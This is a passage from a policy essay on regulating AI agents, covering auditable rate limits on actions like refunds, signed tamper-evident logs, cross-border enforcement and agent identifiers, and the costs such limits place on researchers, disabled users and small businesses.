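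The main reply to the scholars' doubts is that a limit is easier to audit than a judgement. To check whether an employee properly considered a refund, an auditor has to reconstruct what the employee saw and thought, whereas checking that agents stayed within 20 refunds in any hour requires only the time of each refund. A simple program can compare each refund with the one 20 places earlier and report a breach if they are less than an hour apart. It can check a million refunds in seconds, and the auditor doesn't need to understand the model. Unlike a kill switch with a specific trigger, the limit also works against faults that nobody predicted.

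The audit depends on honest records. A deployer could leave refunds out of its log, so the auditor should compare it with the payment company's log. When organisations deal with each other, Reid and colleagues propose that each one cryptographically sign its records and that they all use a shared log that reveals tampering. A signature commits the signer to one version of events, though it doesn't prove that an action took place.

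A firm can also comply with a useless limit, such as a cap of 10,000 refunds an hour that it will never reach. The regulator would have to ask how the firm chose the number, which brings some judgement back in. Timestamps help here as well. If the firm assumed three minutes for each review and the log shows 20 approvals in one minute, the reviewers aren't spending that long.

Regulators also have to act on what they find. Under the AI Act, national authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, and *Regulating AI Agents* warns that agents blur the division of responsibility between them, which could delay intervention. It also finds that governments struggle to pay for the technical expertise. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, Rathi (2026) said that AI is developing faster than traditional regulation. Rathi heads the FCA, which has since announced plans to become an "agentic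 regulator". According to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*, this means using AI to automate more supervision and intervene sooner. Checking timestamps suits that plan well. If the FCA also left it to agents to judge whether a firm treats its customers fairly, its staff would have to oversee those agents and would face the same difficulties as the firms.

### Competition across borders

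A national limit can put a country's firms at a disadvantage, much as a firm's own cap can. Suppose Britain required every agent to wait ten minutes before sending a quote. Buyers whose agents take the first quote would switch from British packaging suppliers to foreign ones.

How much a firm loses to foreign rivals depends on whom the rule covers. The EU AI Act applies to foreign companies when people in the EU use their systems' output, so a European firm and its foreign rivals face the same duties in the EU. That doesn't help the European firm when it competes for customers outside the EU, such as in Brazil.

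A foreign company with no office or assets in Britain may ignore a fine. The regulator could then turn to British banks, which can refuse payments, and British marketplaces, which can refuse listings, so the limit would at least bind foreign companies that need either one.

States can do more together. Reid and colleagues compare shared rules for agents with aviation. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, and it is routine because the International Civil Aviation Organization provides a common framework. Aviation is easier to regulate, though, because airlines are few, aircraft are hard to hide and every airline needs permission to land, while anyone can start an agent at home. So far, states have agreed more on the problem than on what to do about it. More than 30 countries back the International AI Safety Report 2026, which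 finds that people have fewer chances to intervene when an agent fails, but the report doesn't bind those countries to any rule.

Countries are unlikely to agree on the same numerical limit, and they may not need to. They could instead recognise one another's agent identifiers and use the same format for logs, so that a regulator in one country could trace an agent to an accountable person in another. A country that profits from hosting uncapped agents has little reason to join such an arrangement. Members could respond by giving agents from that country the same small shared allowance as anonymous ones.

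### What limits cost legitimate users

Limits also slow people who have done nothing wrong. A researcher who uses an agent to collect 10,000 public prices would need 100 hours under a cap of 100 pages an hour shared across all shops. A blind customer who relies on an agent to read and compare products may need far more requests than a sighted customer who skims one page. The shop can't tell either of them from a nuisance by counting requests.

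Identity checks could shut some people out. Reid and colleagues suggest giving each person at most one root credential and deriving all their agents' identifiers from it. Existing ways to stop people registering twice rely on official documents, phone numbers or credit cards. Some people have none of these, and others have good reason not to show them, such as someone using an agent to find a refuge from a violent partner. Low-risk services like searching and reading could stay open to anonymous agents, with identity checks only for payments and other actions that are hard to undo.

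A shop that sends 20 refunds a day can't spread the cost of logs, identifiers and audits over millions of transactions, as a large company can. Regulators could exempt businesses below a certain volume. But an operator could then split 10,000 actions a day among 100 small companies, and regulators would need reliable identifiers to see that the companies have the same owner.
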